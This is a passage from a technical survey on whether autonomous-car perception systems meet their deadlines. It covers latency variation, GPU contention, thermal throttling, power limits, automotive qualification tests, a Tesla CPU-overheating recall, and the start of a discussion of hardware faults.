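A GPU depends on the CPU to prepare and launch its work. In *Inference time becomes longer*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, qiuwen described an Orin computer on which perception ran steadily by itself, using about two CPU cores. When localisation, planning and control also ran, the load rose to about eight cores and inference became slower and erratic, although the added programs did not use the GPU. Reserving five cores for perception helped only slightly, and nobody in the thread identified the cause. This is one engineer's report, but a test that ran the network alone would not have revealed the problem.

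Que, Liu and Yao (2026), in *FALCON*, measured the effect of contention under controlled conditions by timing ResNet-50 on several devices. On a workstation GPU, the slowest frame took 1.07 times the median when nothing else was running and 2.13 times when another program shared the GPU. On a small AMD board with a busy CPU, the slowest frame took 1.78 times the median. Giving ResNet-50 real-time priority raised this to at least 3.6 times. Reserving CPU cores for it instead lowered the figure to 1.08 times.

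Running times can be steadier on a car computer than on a desktop GPU, even when the desktop is faster. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports this result for the Drive PX2, an older NVIDIA car computer.

#### Queues between networks

Suppose a lane network occupies the GPU for 60 ms and the GPU can't interrupt it. A pedestrian detector that needs 20 ms will finish after 20 ms if the GPU is free, but after 80 ms if the lane network has just started. The extra 60 ms is time spent waiting, since each network computes as fast as it did when tested alone.

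Merging the networks' outputs adds another wait, because the merged result isn't ready until the slowest output arrives. If three networks are each late on 5% of frames, independently of one another, at least one is late on 14%. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) ran three networks on three GPU cards and combined their results within a time window. Combining the results added a delay much larger than the networks' own timing variations put together. The same paper found that cropping images to the interesting regions, a common way to save computation, makes running times vary more, because the crop size changes from frame to frame.

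#### The number of objects

Many detectors delete overlapping boxes by comparing every pair of candidate boxes. Doubling the candidates from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900.

Pham, Costa and colleagues, in *ADPerf* (2025), measured how latency depends on the scene in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. They used a desktop computer with a gaming GPU. In Apollo, the lidar detector took 116 ms on average, against 8 ms for the camera detector and 4 ms for merging the two. The straight line that best fits the lidar times is roughly

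latency = 101 ms + 0.8 ms × number of detected objects,

which gives 109 ms for ten objects and 141 ms for 50. Fewer than 0.3% of the nearly 300,000 recorded scans contained more than 50 detections, so an ordinary test set hardly touches the slow end of this range.

The recordings came from a lidar that makes 20 scans a second. Apollo processes the newest scan and discards any others that arrived in the meantime, and it discarded 52.7% of the scans. Even at Apollo's default of ten scans a second, the detector would fall behind, since it processes only 8.5. Apollo also waits for the lidar before it merges anything, so the camera detections for a discarded scan go unused.

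A detector that is slightly faster than its sensor on average can still fall behind. Pham and colleagues simulated a detector that averaged 95 ms per scan, with a new scan arriving every 100 ms, and an average of 20 scans accumulated. With only 5 ms of slack per scan, the detector takes a long time to recover from one slow frame. The simulation exaggerates the backlog because it assumed exponentially distributed running times, which vary far more than the times the team had measured. Slow frames can still cause a backlog in practice, so engineers need more spare capacity than the average running time suggests.

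ADPerf then introduces a tool of the same name that edits recorded lidar scans to slow detectors down. Adding copies of existing objects raised the average latency of CenterPoint, the type of detector used in Autoware, by 11.5 ms, and the estimated share of discarded scans reached 16.25%. The same edit made PointPillars, the type used in Apollo, slightly faster. Scattering extra points beside the objects slowed PointPillars by up to 6.2 ms. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a worst-case scene reported for one detector is also the worst case for its own.

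Losing those scans had little effect on the next stage. On average, the predicted positions of moving objects shifted by no more than about a third of a metre, probably because the detectors never lost more than two scans in a row.

Pham and colleagues tested a whole system in a simulator, where a car running Autoware had to change lanes within 60 m and did so in 30 seconds. When they added four vehicles in the neighbouring lane, the share of scans that took over 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never moved off again, even when the lane change was safe. They attribute this to discarded scans, which made the tracker lose objects. A lost object comes back without a history, so its predicted path is poor and the car replans repeatedly.

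The explanation is plausible but unproven. The tracker drops an object only after it has gone undetected for over a second, or about ten scans, and a 23% loss rate would rarely produce that many consecutive losses unless the losses cluster. The four extra vehicles also made the lane change itself harder. Running the same scene on a faster computer would have separated the two effects.

#### Networks whose workload changes with the scene

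Some networks save time by skipping empty space, so the amount of computation changes with the input. Que and colleagues compared such networks on occupancy prediction, which marks the parts of the space around the car that are filled. SparseOcc's slowest frame took 2.75 times as long as its median frame. OPUS also skips empty space but processes a fixed number of queries, and its slowest frame took only 1.11 times as long as its median. SparseOcc's running time had almost no correlation with the number of objects or the amount of filled space, so its slow frames would not be concentrated in crowded scenes.

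#### Sensors that run at different rates

*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives typical rates of 30 to 60 frames a second for cameras, 10 to 20 for lidar and 10 to 30 for radar. When software pairs a camera image with the latest scan from a 10 Hz lidar, the scan can be almost 100 ms older than the image before any network starts. If the system discards one scan, the gap can approach 200 ms. The software can wait for a better match, which adds latency, or adjust the older data to match the time of the newer data, which adds error if an object has changed speed. The running time of lidar networks also varies with the number of laser returns, which depends on traffic and weather.

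### The 99.9th percentile in MLPerf Automotive

The MLPerf Automotive benchmark ranks systems by tail latency. For the driving networks, Shojaei and colleagues chose the 99.9th percentile. A higher percentile would be stricter but would take more frames to estimate, and they wanted a run to take about a day, not weeks. The current version, 1.0, covers BEVFormer, UniAD, two networks for single 8-megapixel images, and a language model for the dashboard. The benchmark requires only the 90th percentile for the language model because it isn't critical to safety.

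The benchmark has two modes. In the first, the next image arrives as soon as the computer has finished the last one. The benchmark's rules page for version 0.5 sets 6,636 queries for this mode, so the 99.9th percentile latency depends on the slowest six or seven. In the second mode, images arrive at a fixed rate, as they do from a camera, and the run lasts 100,000 queries. The estimate is much steadier because about 100 frames fall above the percentile.

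The organisers' trial runs show why the choice of percentile matters. On a data-centre GPU, the object detector averaged 73 to 78 ms per image, but its 99.9th percentile was 102 to 107 ms. It would therefore meet a 100 ms budget if judged by its average, but not by its 99.9th percentile. For the segmentation network, which labels every pixel, the 99.9th percentile was about a fifth above the average. The server was shared with other users, which probably raised the 99.9th percentile for both models.

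Shojaei and colleagues report signs that carmakers have begun to ask for these figures when choosing suppliers. However, the figures exclude the time taken to transfer images from the camera, because the test software loads them into memory before the clock starts. Each result is for one network, without the others that would compete with it in a car. The rules also allow results from development boards and early chip samples as well as production car computers, in separate categories. At ten frames a second, 36 frames an hour take longer than the 99.9th-percentile latency, with no limit on how late they can be.

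### Three ways to limit the slowest frame

A true worst-case bound usually comes from static analysis, in which an engineer works through every path in a program, adds up the longest time each step can take on the chip, and keeps the largest total. Many perception networks suit this method quite well because they do the same arithmetic on every frame, but GPUs suit it poorly. A GPU schedules its thousands of threads at run time, the time for a memory access depends on the cache contents and on requests from other processors, and manufacturers publish little about either mechanism. An analyst could assume the slowest case for every access, but this would put the bound so far above the normal running time that hardly any useful network could be shown to meet its deadline.

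#### Measured percentiles

Measuring is the practical alternative. It works on any computer, includes effects that nobody thought to model, and needs no secrets from the chipmaker. Its weakness is that the maximum tends to grow the longer one measures. Que and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on the same input 100,000 times per device, so that any variation had to come from the hardware and system software:

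| Device | Slowest frame ÷ median, worst run |
|---|---|
| AMD KR260 (FPGA board) | under 1.5 |
| RTX 4090 (desktop GPU, idle) | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX (embedded GPU board) | 4.4 |
| NVIDIA L4 (data-centre GPU) | 23.6 |

The comparison favours the AMD board because the team had sole use of it, whereas the L4 was in a shared cluster. None of the GPUs had a real-time configuration, and throttling contributed to some of Orin's slow frames. Orin's slowest frame took 1.1 to 4.4 times the median, depending on power mode and run, so a single good run would have made the board look very steady.

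If a test of N frames has no missed deadlines, the true miss rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 100,000 frames without a miss, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or roughly one miss an hour at ten frames a second. To support a claim of less than one miss per 1,000 hours, a team would need about 3,000 hours of testing without a miss.

One late frame an hour may be acceptable, since the next frame usually arrives in time to make up for it. For many functions, the number of late frames in a row matters more than the total. Late frames probably cluster, because a CPU overload or a crowded junction lasts longer than 100 ms, so a team has to measure runs of late frames directly rather than calculate them from the overall miss rate.

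#### Statistical bounds

When nobody can analyse the hardware step by step, engineers can use extreme value theory to try to predict delays too rare to appear in tests. Hydrologists use the same method to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Engineers take the longest latency in each block of, say, 1,000 frames, fit a curve to these maxima, and read off the latency that only one frame in a billion should exceed.

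The method assumes that future frames will come from the same distribution as the measured ones, but this assumption can easily fail. On the AMD board, a test workload missed its 100 ms deadline on 0.070% of frames in runs after a clean restart, but on 0.671% in a run that followed other activity on the same board. A curve fitted to the first set of runs would have underestimated the miss rate in the later run by a factor of about ten, even though the network and chip were the same. A statistical bound is therefore reliable only to the extent that there is evidence the test covered every state the computer can be in.

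#### Time-predictable design

The other approach is to build the hardware and choose the network so that the running time is fixed in advance. Que and colleagues attempted this for an occupancy network on the AMD board, which contains an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single task. Their circuit for projecting camera features into a top-down map always visits the same 302,558 points. This takes about 0.93 million clock cycles, or 4.7 ms at 200 MHz, regardless of the camera images.

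This bound is real, but it covers only a small part of the work. It excludes the time the circuit spends fetching data from shared memory, which brings the step to 52.5 ms, and to as much as 88.7 ms when the team deliberately saturated the memory. Both times are measurements, like a GPU's, rather than guaranteed limits. The whole network takes about 1.3 seconds per frame, far too slow for driving, so the team tested the 100 ms deadline with a lighter substitute, which still missed it on 0.03 to 0.15% of frames. A data-centre GPU ran the full network in 33.5 ms, and its slowest frame in a test of 2,000 took 57.5 ms, less than a twentieth of the predictable board's normal time.

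Predictable hardware therefore makes the most sense for small, critical functions, where its lower speed doesn't matter. For large networks, isolation is a more practical but partial measure. Nesti and colleagues run neural networks and safety-critical software on one chip under a hypervisor, a program that keeps the two apart, divides the cache between them and reserves memory bandwidth. This mainly protects the safety-critical software, which checks on the networks and can stop the car without waiting for them. The networks themselves can still be late.

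## Heat and power limits

The third premise is that the deployed model produces the same outputs on time at every temperature and power condition the car encounters. Laboratory tests usually cover only one combination, mild air and steady power. In the car, the same computer may have to start at −20 °C, or run after the closed car has sat in the sun for hours.

### Where the heat comes from

A chip turns practically all the electrical power it draws into heat. Most of that power normally goes into switching. Whenever a wire in the chip changes from 0 to 1, the supply charges it up to the operating voltage, and the energy ends up as heat. The switching power is

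P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance of the chip's wires and transistors, α is the share of it that switches in an average clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Halving the clock halves this power, and lowering the voltage by 20% at the same time brings it down to 32%. The two usually fall together, because circuits need less voltage when they have more time for each step. But every chip has a minimum voltage below which its circuits stop working reliably.

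The rest is leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are switched off. Leakage doesn't depend on the clock speed, but it grows faster than linearly with temperature, according to *SparseDVFS* (2026), which describes a method for choosing clock speeds during inference. Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) found that the surrounding temperature changed the power used for inference on a Jetson TX2, an older NVIDIA board, by about 20% on average and by up to 40% for some workloads. Running time changed by 5% at most. A timing test would therefore barely detect the effect, but the cooling system has to remove the extra heat.

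Leakage power also rises with temperature, and the extra power heats the chip further. If leakage rises by 0.3 W per °C and each watt warms the chip by 0.5 °C, a 1 °C rise in air temperature makes the chip about 1.2 °C warmer. With a poor heat sink, where each watt warms the chip by 2 °C, the same rise makes it 2.5 °C warmer.

### How the heat leaves the chip

Heat passes from the silicon through a conducting paste or pad into a metal plate, and from there into a finned heat sink cooled by air or a cold plate cooled by liquid. Each stage has a thermal resistance, which is the temperature difference across it for every watt that flows through. The resistances add up, so once the temperatures have settled:

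T_chip = T_coolant + P × R

NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin Series Thermal Design Guide* (2022) uses this formula to size a heat sink. If the air is at 50 °C, the module draws 50 W and the chip's limit is 97 °C, the total thermal resistance can be at most (97 − 50) ÷ 50, or 0.94 °C/W. The module accounts for 0.36 °C/W, which leaves 0.58 °C/W for the heat sink.

The 0.36 figure applies only if the work is spread evenly over the chip's processors. For a workload concentrated in one small area, NVIDIA gives 0.77 for the same module. At that value, the chip would reach 97 °C at about 35 W with the same heat sink. NVIDIA considers such workloads unusual, but a heat test should still run the car's real mix of software, because an artificial load that draws the same power may heat a different part of the chip.

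The formula gives the final temperature, and the chip takes time to get there. In the simplest model, the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion in every second:

T(t) = T_final − (T_final − T_start) × e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ is the time it takes for the gap between a chip's current and final temperatures to shrink to 37% of its starting size. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, simulated a chip in a sealed enclosure with a τ of 30 seconds and a thermal resistance of 2 °C/W. Running at 25 W in 45 °C air, such a chip would eventually reach 95 °C. If it starts at 55 °C, it reaches 80 °C after 30 seconds and passes the paper's throttling point of 90 °C after about 62 seconds.

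A short benchmark can end before throttling begins. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a vision-language model took 14 to 17 minutes to start throttling. An MLPerf Automotive run of 6,636 queries at 75 ms each lasts a little over eight minutes.

### Clock control, throttling and shutdown

Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) changes a chip's clock speed even when the chip is cool, raising the clock and voltage when there is work and lowering them to save energy when there isn't. An engineer's log on NVIDIA's forum, *Consistent Inference Time & GPU Frequency Stabilization After Initial Runs*, shows how this affects latency. In the first run, the GPU clock of a Jetson AGX Orin moved between about 407 and 611 MHz, and inference times varied widely. From the third run on, the clock stayed near 611 MHz and the average time settled at about 101 ms. The log contains no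 evidence that heat was involved. The 611 MHz ceiling is less than half of the 1.275 GHz on which the chip's TOPS rating is based, probably because the board was in a power-saving mode.

NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin starts throttling when its temperature reaches 99 °C. Software then reads the temperature at regular intervals, calculates how much throttling is necessary, and caps the clocks of the CPU, GPU and other high-power units to match. If that doesn't control the temperature, the hardware cuts the clocks itself, which greatly reduces performance. At 105 °C the module resets. NVIDIA's guide for the smaller Orin modules, *Jetson Orin NX Series and Jetson Orin Nano Series Thermal Design Guide* (2023), gives the same two temperatures but describes a shutdown at 105 °C instead of a reset. The difference would matter in a car, because a computer that resets starts up again by itself.

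The temperature sensors are accurate only to within 3 °C, so throttling can begin when the chip is actually at 96 °C. With a thermal resistance of 0.5 °C/W, a 3 °C error alone reduces usable power by 6 W.

The sequence doesn't always give much warning. *ThermE* (2026), which studied language models on small computers, found that the built-in control reacts only once the chip is near its limit. In another forum thread, *Max ambient temperature for Orin AGX Dev Kit 60W*, a user reported that a developer kit crashed at 48 °C, apparently the air temperature, without throttling first. The reply suggested power consumption might be the cause, so the crash may not have been a thermal shutdown.

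These thresholds apply to Jetson modules, which are not the automotive version of Orin, so a carmaker needs the figures for its own chip and board. The difference is clearest in the cold. The Jetson Orin NX is specified for chip temperatures down to −25 °C, and in the forum thread *Power-On Feasibility of Jetson Orin NX at –40°C Ambient Temperature*, a developer was told that the module would hang during start-up. A car with such a module would have no perception on a very cold morning until a heater had warmed the computer.

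### From hotter coolant to later answers

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular car. Suppose the thermal resistance from chip to coolant is 0.5 °C/W and the chip throttles at 99 °C. The power it can sustain is

P = (99 − T_coolant) ÷ 0.5

The power budget is 68 W with coolant at 65 °C and 28 W with coolant at 85 °C, so a 20 °C rise in coolant temperature cuts the budget by about 59%.

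If the computer normally draws 60 W, it can run at full speed with the cooler coolant but has to drop to 28 W, or 47% of its normal power, with the warmer one. If the voltage can fall in proportion to the clock frequency, power varies with the cube of the frequency, so the frequency only has to drop to about 78% of normal, the cube root of 0.47. If the voltage is already at its minimum, power is proportional to the frequency, which then has to drop to 47%.

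A network is compute-bound if arithmetic determines its speed. It needs a fixed number of clock cycles per image, so its latency is that number divided by the clock frequency:

| | Voltage falls with the clock | Voltage cannot fall |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 78% | 47% |
| Latency of a network that normally takes 60 ms | 77 ms | 129 ms |
| Extra distance travelled at 30 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.1 m |

With a budget of 100 ms, the network still finishes on time in the first case but is always late in the second. Most chips would fall between the two, because their voltage would drop for a while and then reach its minimum.

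The calculation treats all 60 W as switching power. If 10 W were constant leakage, switching power would have to drop from 50 W to 18 W and the clock to 71% or 36%, which would give latencies of 84 or 167 ms respectively.

Time spent waiting for memory can make a slower processor clock less harmful to the frame rate, because the memory doesn't necessarily slow down too. In *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, Marasini and Zhou (2026) ran a small detector, YOLOv8n, on a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan. Lowering the clock by 25% reduced the frame rate by only about 15%, which suggests that about half of the time per frame depended on the clock.

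### What reaches the planner

Heat can affect the planner's input in four ways:

| Outcome | How the planner could detect it |
|---|---|
| The same answers, but later | Compare the image's capture time with the current time |
| Some frames skipped | Look for gaps in the frame numbers |
| A smaller network takes over | Only from a label that says which network produced the output |
| The computer is off | Messages stop, if the planner runs on another computer |

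#### Late answers and skipped frames

Throttling by itself should only delay the answers. Marasini and Zhou got bit-identical outputs at all three clock speeds they tested.

*GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks* (Zou, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that changes in clock speed also cause wrong results. The paper's tool calculated how a GPU's temperature would vary in a car. Instead of heating or cooling a workstation GPU, it changed the GPU's clock speed to match while running altered versions of perception networks from Apollo and Autoware. In 24 hours, it found 18 crashes and three outputs with invalid numbers. Without the simulated temperature changes, it found two crashes and no invalid numbers.

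They attribute the invalid numbers to additions left unfinished at a lower clock speed. This is hard to accept, because a slower clock gives each addition more time. Additions may go unfinished when the clock is too fast for the voltage. One of the crashes is easier to explain. At a low clock speed, a TensorRT computation ran past the system's time limit and the system terminated it, so throttling can prevent a result as well as delay it.

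Slow processing often causes skipped frames as well as late ones. If images arrive every 100 ms and the hot chip takes 129 ms to process each one, it can process only about 78% of them. The detector's software will typically discard the rest, as Apollo did with its lidar scans. A planner that reads the latest object list without checking when the camera took the image can't detect the delay or the skipped frames.

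#### Substitution and shutdown

Substituting a smaller network is the hardest of the four outcomes to detect, because the output still arrives on time and in the usual format. In the simulation by Roy and colleagues, the smallest of four detector settings never missed a deadline, but its agreement with the largest setting was only 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1. Test results for the large network don't show how well the small one performs, so each network needs its own tests. If carmakers design the substitution as a degraded mode, the software can notify the planner and lower the car's speed.

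When a chip shuts down, any computer that regularly receives its messages can easily detect the failure because the messages stop. If the planner runs on the same chip as perception, it stops too, and a separate controller has to detect this and stop the car.

### Measured throttling on small boards

A board with weak cooling throttles easily when it runs vision networks. In *Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference*, Benoit-Cattin, Velasco-Montero and Fernández-Berni (2020) ran image networks for long periods on a small CPU-based board, and throughput fell further as the air warmed from 22 to 36 °C. Roy and colleagues put the largest change in that range at 27.7%. A fan prevented throttling but used extra power.

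In Marasini and Zhou's test, a Raspberry Pi without a fan levelled off at 84.8 °C in a room at about 23 °C and logged 1,823 throttling events in half an hour. It averaged 12.3 frames per second, about 15% less than the 14.5 it averaged with the standard fan. In *Seeing at the Edge*, the Pi slowed by about 24% once it throttled. When the same model ran on a neural accelerator attached to the Pi, the temperature stayed below 56 °C and the speed hardly changed, so moving the work to more efficient hardware can prevent this slowdown.

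NVIDIA's boards had more thermal margin. The Jetson in *Seeing at the Edge* never got above 65 °C. Roy and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Krišlauks and colleagues with a Jetson AGX Orin in an outdoor enclosure at 40 °C. The board throttled under an artificial stress test, with the CPU at 99 °C, but not when running a YOLOv8 detector, which drew about half as much power. However, a single detector is a light load for a chip of that size, and a car's computer usually runs several networks alongside other software.

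None of these measurements comes from a vehicle. Published studies of throttling in cars on the road seem to be very rare, although carmakers can read chip temperatures from their own fleets. The results from small boards show that throttling happens and how it develops, but not how often a production car's perception computer throttles, which depends mostly on its cooling system.

### Scheduling around heat

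If a chip is going to overheat, software can reduce the load before the built-in throttling starts. Marasini and Zhou wrote a scheduler that lowers the maximum clock speed in steps as the temperature rises, waiting at least 20 seconds between changes. It eliminated throttling and used 9.4% less energy per frame than the uncontrolled board, but was 4% slower on average. In exploratory tests with air at 27 °C or more, the scheduler failed because leakage current grew, and a parked car gets much hotter than that.

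*Lotus* (2024) controls the CPU and GPU clocks together on a Jetson Orin Nano, using images from the KITTI driving dataset. It is meant for two-stage detectors, which first propose regions of the image and then examine each one, so their workload changes with the scene. It has to manage both temperature and variation in latency.

Roy and colleagues left the clock alone and changed the network instead. Their software chooses among four settings, made up of a large and a small YOLO11 detector at two image sizes. For each one, it uses the exponential formula to predict the chip's temperature five seconds ahead, and it rules out any setting that would come within 2 °C of the throttling point. They compared this with software that switches only after an answer has come late, and with always using the largest setting. In the main simulation, each trip lasted two minutes:

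| | Always largest | Reacts to lateness | Predicts temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time throttled, air at 45 °C | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Deadlines missed, air at 45 °C | 60% | 44% | 40% |
| Time throttled, air at 55 °C | 76% | 36% | 0% |
| Deadlines missed, air at 55 °C | 88% | 32% | 25% |

With the largest setting at 55 °C, the simulated robot went 91 seconds without a single answer on time.

The miss rates are high everywhere because the team set the deadline at the largest setting's median latency, so that setting was late about half the time even on a cool chip. Adding spare time to the schedule helped more than forecasting temperature. With 25% more time, the software that only reacted to lateness missed 0.5% of deadlines at 45 °C and 1% at 55 °C. It also delivered more accurate answers on time than the predictive version, which had switched to smaller settings unnecessarily.

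A simple rule that blocked the largest setting above 88 °C also prevented throttling on the chip the team had assumed. When they raised the chip's thermal resistance by 20%, it throttled for up to 29% of the trip at 55 °C under this rule, but the forecast, updated with the new value, still prevented throttling. In a car, dust in a heat sink or ageing thermal paste could raise the resistance, so such a rule may stop preventing throttling as the car ages.

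The team simulated the throttling. Its heating formula matched the measured temperature of an Apple laptop to within about 1 °C, but the laptop's fans kept it from throttling.

### Supply dips and power caps

The computer also depends on the car's low-voltage supply. Starting an engine can briefly pull a 12-volt battery well below 9 volts, and in an electric car, power steering and brake motors can cause shorter dips. The computer's voltage regulators draw more current when the input voltage drops. At its full 350 W, for example, the DRIVE AGX Thor kit would draw 29 amperes at 12 volts and 39 at 9 volts, and the extra current increases the voltage loss in the cable.

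Capacitors can bridge only very short power interruptions. Supplying 350 W for 10 ms takes 3.5 joules. A capacitor discharging from 12 to 9 volts would need about 0.11 farads to deliver that energy, which is very large for a circuit board. A second power supply is a more practical protection against longer interruptions.

If the voltage falls too low, the computer resets and perception stops until the computer has restarted. If the voltage at the chip dips only slightly while the clock stays high, circuits can produce wrong bits, which is a hardware fault rather than a delay.

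Power supply faults can also permanently disable a car's computer. According to Electrek, Tesla recalled some cars from model years 2023 to 2025 because a reverse current at power-up could short-circuit the computer's board. Tesla's notice mentions the loss of the rear-view camera image required by US rules, but Electrek reports that the whole computer fails.

Power caps act like heat limits, but they apply even when the chip is cool. The larger Jetson AGX Orin module has an unrestricted mode that can reach 60 W, a 50 W mode, and modes with lower caps. Latency measured in the unrestricted mode may not hold in a car whose designers chose a lower cap.

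### The cost in driving range

An electric car's designers have a reason to set such caps, since computing uses energy that could have moved the car. At a steady speed,

share of range lost = P_automation ÷ (P_driving + P_automation)

If the sensors and computers draw 1 kW, a car that needs 18 kW to drive on a motorway loses about 5% of its range. In slow city traffic, where robotaxis do much of their driving, the same car might average 3.5 kW and lose 22%.

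In *Data Centers on Wheels* (2022), Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman calculated that the computers in a billion automated cars would cause as much greenhouse gas emissions as all the world's data centres did in 2018, if each car drove for an hour a day and its computer averaged 0.84 kW.

Measurements on real cars came later. *Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicle Sensing and Compute Load on a Chassis Dynamometer* (2023) tested an electric Kia Soul on rollers over a standard mix of city and highway driving. The car's range fell by 5.6% with the sensors on, and by 12.2% with both the sensors and the computing load. Albano, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used road data from one of the first commercial Level 3 cars, which can drive themselves in limited conditions while the driver looks away. Automation raised fuel consumption by about 10% compared with manual driving in similar conditions.

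InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?* reports how much power automated driving uses. Early cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, used 1.5 to 3 kW for automation. Waymo's cars use about 1 kW. The electric carmaker Rivian is aiming for 1.1 kW, and a vice-president at Lucid, a competing carmaker, describes 500 W as the industry's working target.

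The article also attributes the short range of Motional's robotaxi, a converted Hyundai Ioniq 5 rated at 168 miles, against 303 for the ordinary car, to its sensors and computers. Their power use is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it would have to be 80% of the power used for driving. The ordinary car uses roughly 0.25 kWh per mile, or 7.5 kW at 30 miles per hour, so the sensors and computers would need about 6 kW, twice the highest figure for Cruise. The extra weight and the air resistance of the roof sensors probably contribute a good deal.

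Reducing the computer's power draw to preserve driving range can affect reliability, depending on how it is done. A team that has to cut power from 1 kW to 500 W can use more efficient chips, but it can also lower the clock speeds, compress the networks further or leave out spare capacity. The last three options are cheaper, but each reduces the margin for meeting the processing deadline.

### What qualification tests cover

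Carmakers normally require chips that meet AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council. It sorts chips into grades by the range of surrounding temperatures in which they must work:

| Grade | Temperature range |
|---|---|
| 0 | −40 to 150 °C |
| 1 | −40 to 125 °C |
| 2 | −40 to 105 °C |
| 3 | −40 to 85 °C |

To qualify a chip, the manufacturer puts samples through stress tests. One test typically runs the chips for 1,000 hours at high temperature. Another repeatedly heats and cools them, which strains the solder and packaging. Engineers measure the samples electrically before and after, and a chip passes if it still meets its specification. NVIDIA's Jetson guide refers instead to JESD47, a standard for chips of all kinds.

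ISO 16750 covers the complete electronic unit, including its board, housing and connectors. It describes tests for supply voltage, vibration, temperature, humidity and contact with chemicals such as fuel. The supply tests include short dips and the voltage drop when an engine starts. The standard also classifies how a unit behaves. In class A, every function works as designed during and after the test. In class C, a function may stop during the test if it recovers by itself afterwards. The carmaker and its supplier decide which class each function needs. A computer that resets during a voltage dip and then restarts can pass at class C, so that class is unsuitable for a pedestrian detector at 100 km/h, though it may be adequate for a radio.

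Passing these tests doesn't show that a network meets its deadline. The chip's operating-life test runs patterns that exercise its circuits, not the carmaker's perception software. Throttling is meant to help the chip survive, so a chip that halves its clock speed in a hot chamber is working as designed. In the earlier example, coolant at 99 °C would leave the chip no power budget, although the chip could survive that temperature undamaged.

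Even a test of the complete unit can miss the problem if "works as designed" only means that the computer keeps sending messages. To test the third premise, engineers have to run all the software in the chamber at the hottest coolant temperature and lowest voltage the car allows until the temperature settles, and record the latency of every frame and the clock speed. To pass, the unit must meet the deadline.

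### A recall that began with an endurance test

In 2022, Tesla recalled cars because one of their processors could overheat (US recall 22V-296). Tesla's *Chronology of Defect Determination* (2022) dates the discovery to December 23, 2021, when a routine endurance test at high temperature showed that a CPU for the Model 3 and Model Y was throttling. Eleven days later, a service centre replaced the CPU of a 2021 Model S whose centre screen had rebooted during fast charging, and sent the old part to Tesla's engineers.

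The engineers collected more replaced CPUs, and in February and March they built units in different configurations and ran the endurance test on them to find the cause. They then used a thermal resistance model and temperature readings from cars to estimate how many vehicles had the problem. Tesla decided on the recall on April 26, 2022. By May 2 it had counted 59 warranty claims and 59 field reports that were or might be related, and it knew of no crashes or injuries.

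Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) covers 129,960 cars and estimates that about 1% had the defect. According to the report, the infotainment CPU, which runs the centre screen, might not get enough cooling while the car was fast-charging or preparing to, and could slow down or restart. The screen could then lag or go blank, and the driver could lose the rear-view camera image, windscreen controls, drive selector and warning lights. In *Tesla Soft-Recalls 130,000 Cars Due to Overheating Ryzen APUs*, Tom's Hardware suspects that the CPU shared a liquid cooling loop with the battery, which needs most of the cooling during a fast charge, but Tesla's report gives no cause. Tesla fixed the problem with a software update that manages the CPU's temperature better.

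The report lists only screen functions and doesn't mention the driver-assistance networks, so this was not a perception failure. Owners' reports of overheating after FSD v14 Lite, a later update to Tesla's driver-assistance software, concern a different computer. Still, the screen failures show how heat can disable a safety-relevant function in cars already on sale. The earliest affected cars dated from February 2021, more than ten months before the endurance test revealed the throttling. The heat came from computing and charging together, which a test of the processor alone might never have reproduced.

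## Hardware faults and their effect on perception

The fourth premise is that hardware faults do not corrupt the perception system's output without being detected. Testing it requires measuring how often a fault changes the output and how many of those changes the system detects. The less often faults change the output, the less the car depends on detecting the changes.

Many faults have no effect, such as a bit flip in a memory cell that the chip overwrites before reading. Other faults crash the program, which the rest of the system can detect because the program's messages stop. The most important outcome here is silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error.

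### Types of fault

Engineers sort hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault happens once and leaves the chip undamaged, as when a particle of radiation flips one bit. An intermittent fault comes and goes. A cracked solder joint, for example, may lose contact only when the board is hot. A permanent fault, such as a multiplier's lowest output bit always reading 1, stays until someone replaces the part.

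A brief fault can have a lasting effect, depending on where it strikes:

| Place | What goes wrong | Frames affected by one transient fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in memory | The network computes with a wrong weight | Every frame until the software rewrites the weight |
| Activation | One intermediate value for one image is wrong | Usually one |
| Arithmetic unit | One product or sum is wrong | Usually one |
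| Control logic | The chip fetches the wrong data, or skips or repeats work | One, or all of them if the program hangs |

A permanent fault in an arithmetic unit can affect every frame, because the network sends its numbers through the same damaged circuit each time.

The effect of a hardware fault also depends on how often the chip reuses the faulty value. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, point out that the chip reads a value in an arithmetic unit only once but may read a value in a buffer many times. A convolution applies the same weight across the image, so a single wrong weight can affect the whole output of a layer.

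### Causes

At ground level, the radiation that flips bits is mainly neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging. A particle leaves electric charge in the silicon, and if enough of that charge collects in a storage cell, the cell's bit flips.

Low voltage makes bits easier to flip, because less charge holds each one in place. It also slows the circuits, and if an addition is unfinished when the next clock tick arrives, the chip stores whatever value is on the wires, which may be wrong. A carmaker that lowers the voltage to extend driving range reduces the margin against both kinds of error.

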